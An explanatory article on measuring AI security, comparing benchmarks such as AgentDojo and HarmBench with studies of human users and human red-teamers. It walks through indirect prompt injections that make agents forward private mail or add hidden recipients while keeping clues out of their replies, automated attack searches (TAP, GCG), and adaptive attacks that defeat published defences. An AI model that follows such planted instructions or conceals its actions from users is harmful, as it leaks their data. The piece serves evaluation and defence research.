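# Human-centred evaluation of AI security and privacy vulnerabilities compared with automated benchmarking

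## How a weakness in an AI system becomes harm to a person

Like other software, AI systems have security flaws, and researchers look for them in two main ways. In automated benchmarking, a program runs stored or machine-generated attacks against a system and counts how many succeed. In human-centred evaluation, researchers study whether people encounter such attacks in ordinary use, whether they notice and stop them, and whether they lose anything. The two methods mostly measure different stages of the process by which a flaw harms someone, though both can appear to measure how safe a system is.

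An AI assistant in an email program might have permission to read the inbox and send messages because its owner asks it each morning to summarise new mail and draft replies. A stranger then sends an email containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward every message that mentions a bank to an outside address. The assistant forwards the messages and then produces an ordinary summary. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) includes nearly the same case, in which a model in an email client forwards certain messages to an attacker's inbox.

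The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The owner's request, the developer's standing rules and the stranger's email all arrive as text. Developers train models to give some of that text priority over the rest, and they filter what comes in, but neither measure guarantees that a model won't follow instructions in the email.

### The terms

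A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets someone make an AI system act against the interests of its user or operator, or reveal information it should not. The weakness can be outside the model. NIST's general glossary entry for *vulnerability* covers security procedures and internal controls as well as the system itself. In the email case, the permission to send mail to any address without asking is arguably as much of a weakness as the model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions.

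The assistant is an *agent*, a model that acts through tools, for example by reading mail, browsing or running code. The attack on it is an *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker places instructions in material the system reads, and the system follows them instead of its user's. In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. An indirect injection comes from a third party, and NIST points out that the user is often the one harmed. *Privacy leakage* means that information reaches someone who should not have it. It can happen without an attacker, for example when an assistant quotes a confidential message in a reply to the wrong colleague.

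*Red teaming* is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, whether by people, software, or both. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that the more automated forms of red teaming overlap with benchmarking. Both kinds of test need a *threat model*, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can do, what they want, and what counts as success. For the email assistant, the attacker might be an outsider who wants private messages and can send mail but cannot touch the software. The attack succeeds when a private message reaches an address the attacker controls. A test built on this threat model would not cover attacks by a dishonest employee of the email provider.

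### From exposure to loss

Four things have to happen before the owner of the mailbox loses anything. A message carrying an attack must reach the assistant (exposure). The assistant must follow it (compromise). Everyone who could still intervene, from the owner to the bank's fraud department, must fail to do so. And the stolen mail must then cost the owner something. Multiplied together, these give a simple account:

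expected loss = tasks × chance of exposure × chance of compromise × (1 − chance it is stopped) × loss per case

This example uses invented numbers. Users give an assistant 1,000,000 tasks in a year, and one task in 10,000 exposes it to an attack, for a total of 100 exposures. The assistant follows the attack's hidden instructions in 5% of these, resulting in 5 compromises. Somebody stops 10% of those, leaving 4.5. At $200 a case, the expected loss for the year is $900.

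If the developer retrains the model and halves the compromise rate to 2.5%, the loss falls to $450. If the developer instead keeps the same model and redesigns the screen so that people stop 55% of compromises rather than 10%, the share that gets through drops from 90% to 45%, and the loss again falls to $450. On a benchmark, the retrained assistant would look twice as good as the redesigned one, though their users lose the same amount. An improvement of 45 percentage points is a lot to expect from a screen redesign, but the higher the share people already stop, the smaller the improvement needed to halve the loss. If they already stop 90%, stopping another five percentage points is enough.

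Security analysts have long broken risk into separate factors. NIST defines it as a function of how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry consortium standard, further divides likelihood into how often an attacker comes into contact with an asset, how likely the attacker is to then act, and how likely that act is to cause a loss. In the standard, "vulnerability" means that last probability, which combines the chance that the attack compromises the system with the chance that nothing then prevents the loss. For AI agents, these two chances are worth separating because a developer can change one without changing the other.

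Loss per case is the roughest estimate of the five terms. Most forwarded emails are probably worthless to a thief, but one password-reset message might let the thief empty an account. An average loss of $200 could therefore mean that almost nobody loses anything and a few people lose thousands. Embarrassment also has no obvious dollar value.

### Why the factors move together

The Open Group assumes that its risk factors are independent. This assumption makes the calculation easy, but it is probably wrong in at least two ways for attacks on AI agents.

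Attackers respond to what pays. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993), a study of fraud against cash machines, noted that organised crime in many countries ignored the machines for years while losses stayed low, and that the effect was dramatic once criminals took an interest. If the same happened to the email assistant and exposure rose from one task in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the yearly loss would rise from $900 to $9,000 with no change in the software or its users. Attackers can also respond to improvements. If the compromise rate halved, they might go elsewhere, and the loss would fall by more than half. Or they might send twice as many messages and take as much as before, which seems at least as likely because another email costs almost nothing to send.

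The share of compromises that users stop also depends on how visible the attacks are. Suppose four of the five compromises leave a visible trace, such as an odd sentence in the morning summary, and one leaves none. If users stop half of the visible ones and never the hidden one, they stop 2 out of 5, or 40%, and the loss is $600. If the developer then installs a filter that blocks every visible attack, the compromise rate falls from 5% to 1%. Keeping the 40% stopping rate in the formula gives a predicted loss of $120, but the actual loss is $200 because users never stop the hidden attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public attacking competition that took visibility into account. Entrants had to make an agent do something harmful and also keep any clue out of its final response, on the grounds that users tend to see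 only that response.

The formula is still exact if each rate describes the attacks that got past the previous step, but published rates rarely do. The compromise rate typically comes from one set of attacks and the stopping rate from another, in a different product with different people, so multiplying them gives a rough estimate at best.

### What each method measures

| Step | In the email case | Main source of evidence |
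|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How often a message with hidden instructions reaches the assistant | Records of real traffic and incidents |
| Compromise | How often the assistant forwards the mail | Benchmarks and red teaming |
| Failure to stop | How often nobody prevents the damage | Experiments with users |
| Loss | What the stolen mail costs its owner | Incident reports, complaints, interviews with victims |

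In a benchmark, the tester presents every attack to the system, so exposure is 100%, and measurement usually stops at the system's output or action. The resulting attack success rate estimates how often attacks compromise the system under the tester's threat model. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI evaluation, likewise argues that benchmarks measure immediate output and cannot account for how people interpret and act on it. The paper pairs red teaming, which identifies failures, with field testing, which establishes how far those failures extend in regular use.

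Evidence from people is also incomplete, because interviews and complaints only cover what somebody noticed. People who don't know that their mailbox leaked can't report it. A survey could therefore find few victims because attacks are rare or because they are well hidden.

"Human testing" can refer to two kinds of study in this research. In one, researchers study people as the users whom an attack might harm. In the other, people work as attackers for pay or prizes, and their successes count towards the compromise rate just as a program's would. Only the first kind provides evidence about whether anyone stops a compromise. The 464 entrants in He and Zharmagambetov's competition were attackers. They wrote the attacks themselves, so their results cannot show how many office workers, who would not know there was an attack, would have spotted one.

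### Two studies from before AI agents

Well before language models, security researchers found that a sound mechanism does not always keep its users safe. Banks' cash machines used encryption to protect customers' PINs. Their designers borrowed a threat model from the defence sector, which assumed a technically skilled enemy who might break the codes or tamper with messages between machine and bank. In 1992 hundreds of British customers sued over "phantom withdrawals" that they said they had not made. Anderson, whom the plaintiffs retained as an expert, interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements, and found that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures. In the 1994 magazine version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, he reported that two of the hundreds of documented failures involved skilled attacks. The main causes of phantom withdrawals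 were program bugs, cards stolen from the post, and theft by bank staff.

One bank fraud illustrates all the later steps. A bank clerk issued an extra card on the account of a woman in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank's software omitted from her posted statements any item that had already appeared on a statement printed at a cash machine, so the clerk could hide the thefts by printing statements there. When the woman complained, the bank did not believe her. The thefts were discovered because the clerk confessed. Testing the encryption would not have revealed any of this. Warnings also did little by themselves. The tamper-resistant boxes in which banks kept their encryption keys could signal that a programmer was experimenting with them, but few banks had written the software to detect the signal and act on it.

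The dispute also shows how hard it is to get an honest count from the party that would have to pay. A British minister put errors at no more than two in three million transactions. Under pressure from the litigation that became 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson's own guess was 1 in 10,000. British banks turned complainants away and kept no central record of complaints, so they could not follow the pattern of fraud even for their own purposes. (American banks had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove fraud by the customer.)

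Anderson's cases came largely from disputes and prosecutions, and he was working for one side. A skilled attack that left no trace would be missing from them. The main finding still looks sound, because only an enormous bias could overturn a ratio of two in hundreds.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, applies Anderson's point to AI. Gaikwad argues that a benchmark shows how thoroughly an attacker has searched a given threat model, but cannot reveal a harm that the threat model omits. In a small test, Gaikwad gave an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful requests from a standard English benchmark, both in English and in machine translation. The model gave no unsafe answers to the 75 English prompts and 35 to the 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Another model labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones,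 so the exact rates are not very reliable. Gaikwad concludes that automation can search a threat model but cannot widen it from within. The experiment slightly qualifies this conclusion, because once a person had thought of trying other languages, software extended the test to them in about two hours on a laptop.

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested whether people could use PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email that had a good interface by the standards of the day. Twelve experienced email users who knew little about cryptography each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues, signed and encrypted. Although the cryptography worked throughout, only four participants succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seems to have gone on believing that the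 program had encrypted it. Seven of the eleven who worked out how to encrypt used only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read the message.

Four of the twelve participants succeeded, which gives a 95% interval for the success rate of about 14% to 61%. That is too wide to establish a failure rate, but the test was meant to find severe usability problems, not to estimate how common they were. The paper's lasting contribution is its account of what such a test has to capture. It defines security software as usable if the people expected to use it are reliably made aware of the security tasks they need to perform, can work out how to do them, avoid dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using the software. It also notes that once a secret has been exposed, even briefly, someone else may already have it. Two of the three participants who sent the itinerary unencrypted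 realised it immediately but could not get it back. Likewise, the email assistant's owner who finds the forwarded messages in the sent folder has detected the attack but not stopped it.

Whitten and Tygar also saw that people's main goal in using email is to send messages, not to manage security, so a tester who prompts them to do a security task supplies the awareness the test is meant to measure. Their own study partly had this problem because its instructions explicitly asked for an encrypted message. It could show whether people were able to encrypt, but not whether they would have thought to do it. An experiment on the email assistant could have the same problem, since participants who are told to look out for suspicious behaviour will probably stop more attacks than they would while busy with their usual email.

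## How automated tests produce an attack success rate

Testers usually estimate the compromise rate with a program that plants an attack, runs the assistant, checks what happened, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Published attack success rates for AI agents range from 0% to nearly 100%, and much of that variation comes from how testers chose the attacks and counted the attempts.

### One test case from start to finish

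*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which researchers were still building on in 2026. The benchmark simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. The office suite has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive full of invented data, and an agent can use 24 tools to read and change them.

Each test case pairs a *user task* with an *injection task*. The user task might be to count the user's appointments on a certain day. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as having the agent email a security code to an outside address. The benchmark also stores the tool calls that each user task requires, so the software can identify the entries the agent must open. The software inserts the attacker's text into one of these entries, in a field that an outsider could plausibly have written, such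 as the description of a calendar event.

The agent then works as it normally would. It receives the user's question, calls the calendar tool, and reads the result, which contains the planted instruction. It might then answer the question, send the code, or do both. When it finishes, one short program uses the agent's answer and the state of the simulated office before and after the run to check whether the agent did the user's task. A second program checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote these checks as code because a model acting as judge would also have to read the planted instruction and might follow it.

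The benchmark produces three figures. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The *targeted attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. This rate is hard to interpret without benign utility, because an agent that can't use the email tool will look secure. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a weak model often fails at the attacker's task even when it tries.

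The check on the attacker's goal doesn't account for what the user could have seen. If the code reached the outside address, the attack counts as a success, whether or not the agent mentioned the email in its answer. That difference matters a lot to a user who might have changed the code in time after learning of the email.

The first version of AgentDojo had 629 cases, because it paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment: 40 × 6 in the office suite, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in banking. It has since grown, and *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classified 949 cases, 560 of them in the office suite. An average over all cases now gives the office suite 59% of the weight, up from 38%, so two AgentDojo rates from different years can differ even if the agents behave identically.

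Success in a jailbreak test usually depends only on what the model writes, so there is no mailbox to inspect. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard jailbreak benchmark, tested 18 attack methods against 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes how the benchmark sorts forbidden behaviours by subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and by form, such as requests with a realistic backstory. A separate model, trained to approximate human judgements, classifies each response as harmful or not, and the attack success rate includes its errors.

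### Attacks that software writes

The simplest tests use the same attack text in every case, with a different goal filled in. More demanding tests use an automated attacker, which searches for text that works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most such attackers as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how well each works against the target, selects the best, and revises its approach before the next round.

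Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran two of these loops inside AgentDojo. The first, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses three models. An attacker model writes several versions of the planted instruction, and the software discards any that no longer match the goal. The target agent then runs with each remaining version. An evaluator model reads the agent's first response and rates from 1 to 10 how inclined the agent seems to comply. The attacker model receives the score, the response and a record of any tools the agent called, and writes new versions. The score only guides the search. AgentDojo's own code determines whether the attack succeeded, so the attack counts as failed if the agent writes that it will send the email but never sends it.

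The other loop, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs access to the target model's weights. It starts with a string of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and uses the weights to estimate which substitutions would make a compliant reply more likely. It tries a batch of them, keeps the best, and repeats. The result usually looks like gibberish. Nasr and colleagues describe the usual settings as 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce a string of 20 tokens.

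Across 80 pairs of user and injection tasks, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GCG succeeded in 24.1%. The agent, tasks and scoring were the same, so the difference is entirely due to the attack method. TAP's rate on GPT-5, a much stronger model, was about 5%. Attacks that Hofer and colleagues had optimised on the small models did not transfer to GPT-5. They also found that stronger attacker models wrote more effective injections, but some models with heavy safety training refused to write any. A test that relied on one of those models would make the target look safer than it is.

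### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates future patients' chances. That probability depends on the attacks' goals, the conditions (such as the attacker's access and budget), the criterion for success, and how the tester combines several attempts at one goal into one result. If two tests differ in any of these, their rates estimate different probabilities. Comparing them is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, and larger samples don't make the rates comparable.

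The last item probably causes the most confusion, because "attack success rate" sounds like the share of attacks that succeed. Usually it is the share of *goals* that the attacker achieves, and the tester may allow many attempts at each. Suppose that each attempt at some goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

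1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. An attack that works once in a hundred tries will nearly always work at least once in 392.

One research team proposed a jailbreak that changes only the settings a model uses to pick its next word. In a published comparison, the team reported a success rate of 0.89 for this method on Llama 2 13B, against 0.31 for the GCG attack. It drew eight responses under each of 49 settings for its own method, 392 in all, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, but it drew only one response for GCG. *Comparison requires valid measurement* concludes that these success rates cannot show which method is more effective.

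Chouldechova and her co-authors then tried no special attack. They put 160 requests from another jailbreak study to Llama 2 7B exactly as written, 50 times each, with the randomness of its output set high. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported 31% for the same unmodified requests with one response each, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods, though with a somewhat different judge. Llama 2 is a 2023 model, so the 83% doesn't show how current models would perform, but the effect of resampling is general. The figure exaggerates how much harm the model did, since many of the 160 requests were innocuous. One was about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and her co-authors judged that only one of ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly would.

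The formula applies to a single goal, and an average over goals can hide large differences between systems. Suppose every goal has a 1% chance per attempt on one system, while on another, one goal in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Both systems have a 1% success rate on a single attempt, but after 392 attempts the first system's rate is 98% and the second's is still 1%. The experiments on Llama 2 showed a milder version of this effect. Increasing the randomness left the single-attempt rate at around 20%, except at the highest settings, but raised the rate over 49 attempts because many requests that had practically no chance of success now had a small one.

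### The figures in developers' system cards

AI companies publish injection results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model. The 2026 figures below come from accounts of those cards by VentureBeat, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), The Decoder (*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*) and TechRepublic (*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). Gray Swan is a security firm that runs its own injection test.

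| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Agent without added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Same | Up to 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
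| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average over attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

The two rows for Opus 4.6 describe the same kind of attack. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, the formula would predict a rate of 95% after 15 attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured rate was 78.6%, so about a fifth of the scenarios withstood every attempt and the model's weaknesses were concentrated in the others. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%, and in a coding setting it was 0%.

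The reported success rate of injection attacks is almost twice as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Opus 5, but the two rates measure different things. The Opus 5 rate allows 15 attempts, while the Sol rate is an average over individual attempts. If Sol's 3.77% applied equally to every scenario, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 44% of them. Even this comparison wouldn't show that Opus 5 is safer, because the two companies used different attacks in different environments.

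The 0.41% for Fable 5 could be the share of scenarios that attackers broke after 200 attempts at each, which would make the coding agent very robust. It could also be the share of individual attempts that worked, in which case 200 attempts would break 56% of scenarios if every scenario were equally vulnerable. Hofer and colleagues' results for GPT-5 have a similar problem. The success rate is about 5%, but 30% when a success on any of four attempts counts. Four attempts can at most quadruple the rate, to 20%, so the two figures probably don't count the same attempts.

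The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that matter, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

Newer models have come out since. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September card, notes better robustness to indirect injection. The November card for Fable 5.2, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), again has a section on the subject.

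### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can err by missing a real success or by reporting a false one. Let *a* be the true success rate, the share of responses that really meet the criterion. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it also marks as successes. Real successes make up *a* of all responses and contribute TPR × *a* to the measured rate. Failures make up the other 1 − *a* and contribute FPR × (1 − *a*). So

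expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example with two equally vulnerable systems, both with *a* = 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. This could happen, for example, if the judge had a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, which gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second, which gives 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. Its accuracy would be (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80 on the first system and (0.76 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.80 on the second. A tester who checked only the overall accuracy would report a gap of 14 percentage points between two equally vulnerable systems.

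The developers of one jailbreak noticed that their judges often marked a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which was rare with other models.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they increasingly are with new models. If the true rate is 1%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected measured rate is 0.009 + 0.0495, or nearly 6%. Most of the reported successes would be mistakes. Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random. If the tester draws 392 responses per goal and counts the attack as successful when any of them is flagged, the measured success rate is 98%, by the same calculation as before.

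People can correct for this by hand-labelling a sample of responses, separately for each system and each attack method, and using it to estimate the judge's error rates. Rearranging the formula gives *a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which recovers 0.5 for both systems in the example. Chouldechova and her co-authors recommend reporting judges' errors in this way and say that jailbreak studies rarely do. The correction assumes that the error rates stay the same when attackers optimise against the judge, but they may not. Nasr and colleagues warn that adversarial text can fool a model used as a judge, and they checked all their own successful attacks by hand.

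### Fixed attacks and adapted attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers, which typically used a fixed set of known attacks or a generic search with little computing power. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of search they thought most likely to beat it, adapted the search to that defence, and gave it plenty of computing power. These adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition for human attackers.

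Three of the defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks off part of the text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on that task. With these two defences, success rates were as low as 1% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks but above 95% for the adapted search. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, adds a prompt that software has optimised to prevent harmful answers. Two kinds of automated attack succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time on HarmBench. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of injections, rose from 2% to 96% on AgentDojo. Four of the defences were filters that scan text for signs of an attack. The attacker received each filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback, and got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past PIGuard 71% of the time.

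MELON, another of the 12, shows how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. It runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, they must have come from the planted text. When the attacker didn't know about this method, a search for working attacks succeeded 76% of the time against an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B. Once the attacker had the MELON paper and its code, the search soon found instructions that stayed inactive during the second run, and the rate rose to 95%.

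These rates are upper estimates of the danger to an ordinary user. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and deliberately ignored how much effort that took. A thief who sends the same email to a million inboxes has no access to the filter's confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues say filters are worth having because they block unsophisticated attacks. For the email assistant's owner, the compromise rate behind such a defence is therefore between 1% and 95%, depending on who is attacking, and neither test narrows that range. The adapted attacks do show that a near-zero rate on a fixed test is very weak evidence of safety against anyone who has studied the defence.

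### What fixed tests are good for

Fixed tests are still useful for comparing systems under identical conditions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four AgentDojo environments, with each model's randomness set to zero, and applied one scoring procedure to the stored logs. Anyone with the same logs can recompute the rates or try a different scoring rule. Human testers would need thousands of sessions to put 13 models through hundreds of cases each, and they would improve along the way, so the last model would face more skilled attackers than the first.

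Developers can also rerun the same cases after every update (*regression testing*) to see whether any attacks that used to fail now work. On Gray Swan's test, for example, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Because the test and the number of attempts were the same, this comparison is more informative than any ranking of Opus 5 against a competitor's model that was tested differently. It would be less informative if developers trained their models on the test's attacks, because the rate could then fall without the models resisting other attacks any better.

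The other strength of a fixed test is that it covers a stated set of attacks completely. A software team can list the 50 injections it worries about most and confirm that its agent has faced every one, though this doesn't establish that those 50 are the right ones to test.

### Which attacks the tests leave out

In November 2026, Chang and colleagues published a taxonomy for describing what a set of injections covers. It classifies each attack together with the user's task and the system that processes it, along nine dimensions with two categories each.

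| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Source | The system treats the source as untrusted, or as trusted |
| Fragmentation | The attack arrives in one piece, or in several |
| Visibility | The user's view shows the planted text, or hides it |
| Interpretability | A person could understand the text directly, or only after decoding or translating it |
| Conditionality | The instruction applies at once, or only if some condition holds |
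| Agent state | The attack leaves the agent's memory and settings alone, or changes them for later tasks |
| Topic | The attack has nothing to do with the user's task, or concerns the same subject |
| Intended effect | The attack changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content |
| Original task | The attack disrupts the user's task, or leaves it intact |

Most of the attacks in nine injection benchmarks were visible, in one piece, in plain language, unconditional, and without lasting effect on the agent. The opposite categories appeared mainly in benchmarks built specifically to study them. The nine dimensions used to classify the attacks form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of categories, for 144 combinations in total. Nineteen of these appeared in none of the benchmarks. The number of cases in a benchmark was a poor indicator of how varied its attacks were, because a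 large benchmark can consist of many variations on a few attacks.

Two of the dimensions, visibility and interpretability, directly affect whether a person could catch an attack. Visibility depends on how the content is viewed. An agent that reads a web page's code will read text in its hidden comments, but someone looking at the page in a browser will not see it. Interpretability depends on the reader, since some users can understand an instruction in Yoruba but most cannot. Both dimensions cover only what a user could see by looking. The email assistant's owner asked for a summary to avoid reading every message, so an attack that Chang and colleagues would label visible might be in an email that nobody opens.

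Both dimensions also concern the planted text. The agent's behaviour can reveal an attack even when the text is hidden, or conceal one when the text is in plain view, which is why He and Zharmagambetov's competition had a separate rule about clues in the final response. The taxonomy's last two dimensions cover this behaviour. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to a supervisor, and a planted instruction adds the attacker as a second recipient. The agent sends an email, as the user expected, and the supervisor gets the report. A check that covers only which tools the agent used or whether it completed the task will miss the attack, and a busy user probably would too.

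Chang and colleagues then tested whether the gaps matter. They paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office suite with one of the benchmark's attacks, then had a model rewrite every case so that the attack was conditional, related to the user's topic, and aimed only at the content of the agent's actions. None of the 40 original attacks had succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the smaller versions of OpenAI's model, but 7 of the 40 rewritten ones did (17.5%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 32%). They had picked Luna partly for its good performance on the original cases, so some increase was likely, and the rewriting could alter the user's task as well as the attack. Still, the increase is large given that the simulated office and its tools stayed the same.

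They also tested both sets against four defences. None of the original attacks succeeded. Eight of the rewritten ones got past MELON, one more than succeeded with no defence. Three got past each of two defences that screen text for injections. The agent completed 90% of users' tasks with one of these, PromptArmor, but only 40% with the other. CaMeL, which separates planning actions from reading untrusted text, let one attack through, and the agent completed 27.5% of the tasks. Rewriting the attacks took little effort once people had specified the three properties. The software produced 35 acceptable variants on the first try and the remaining five within three tries.

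## Human attackers compared with automated attackers

People can also estimate the compromise rate, by attacking a system for pay, prizes or practice. Two well-known comparisons from 2025 seem to disagree on whether they do this better than software. In one, people who used automation succeeded more often than people who worked by hand. In the other, a crowd of human attackers beat an automated search. The number of tries probably explains much of both results, because the winning side made far more of them each time. A newer automated attacker has since beaten typical human attackers by a wide margin. But the organisers of all these contests decided in advance what counted as success, so none of the contests tested whether people or software are better at noticing dangers that nobody had listed.

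### People with scripts and people without

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a free website where visitors try to break AI systems. In a typical challenge, a model guards a secret string and the visitor has to extract it. Visitors can type into a chat window or write a script that sends prompts automatically. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges.

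The analysis counts all of one user's work on one challenge as a single case. Of about 6,630 cases, 347 included at least one automated session. Users eventually solved the challenge in 69.5% of those 347 cases, compared with 47.6% of the cases in which they worked only by hand.

The records didn't show who had used a script, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models on less obvious cases. The labels therefore depend partly on persistence. A visitor who typed three prompts and gave up would normally count as a manual failure. There were probably many such visitors, since the median user made 18 attempts in total and 41% of users never solved anything.

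Automated sessions were also much longer. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session, but these can't both be right. The data contain 868 automated sessions, which at 472.5 attempts each would come to about 410,000, nearly twice the total. If the manual average is correct, automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts, which is still nine times as many. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, yet users solved 48.8% of the challenges they took on, so trying again clearly mattered. (The chance of at least one success rises with every attempt, as with the attack success rates in system cards.)

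The challenge-by-challenge figures suggest that automation's higher success rate doesn't come from people saving their scripts for easier challenges. If the manual users had spread their efforts over the challenges in the same proportions as the automated cases, their success rate would still have been about 48%. The classification of users who mixed both methods doesn't explain the gap either. A single automated session was enough to put a case in the automated group, so a user whose script failed and who then solved the challenge by hand counts as a success for automation. However, users solved 63.1% of the 187 mixed cases and 76.9% of the 160 purely automated ones, so moving the mixed cases to the manual group would widen the gap.

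The data can't rule out that better attackers chose automation. Someone with the skill and motivation to write a program that queries a model might well have outperformed the average user by hand too. Only an experiment that assigned the method at random could separate the effect of the script from that of its author's skill and motivation. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the red-teaming company that built Crucible.

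Manual solvers were often faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. Mulla and colleagues attribute this partly to selection, because people are unlikely to write a script for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes.

### A crowd against one search

Nasr and colleagues ran automated attacks on published defences and also held a competition with more than 500 participants. The organisers took pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDojo, and entrants wrote the text to plant. Entrants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was running. Shorter attacks earned more points, and the top prize was $8,000.

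Human attackers and the automated search faced the same problem in 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The automated search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), using up to 800 queries for each. For every combination, at least one person succeeded, which is the source of the often-quoted 100% figure.

The human figure pools all entrants' successes. If each entrant had only a 2% chance of breaking a particular scenario, 200 entrants working independently would have a 98% chance of breaking it at least once. The search had only one run at each scenario. Nasr and colleagues say that its results varied a lot from run to run and that restarts would probably improve them significantly. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed in 97% of scenarios. The true figure would be lower if the nine scenarios that the search failed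 to break were harder than the rest.

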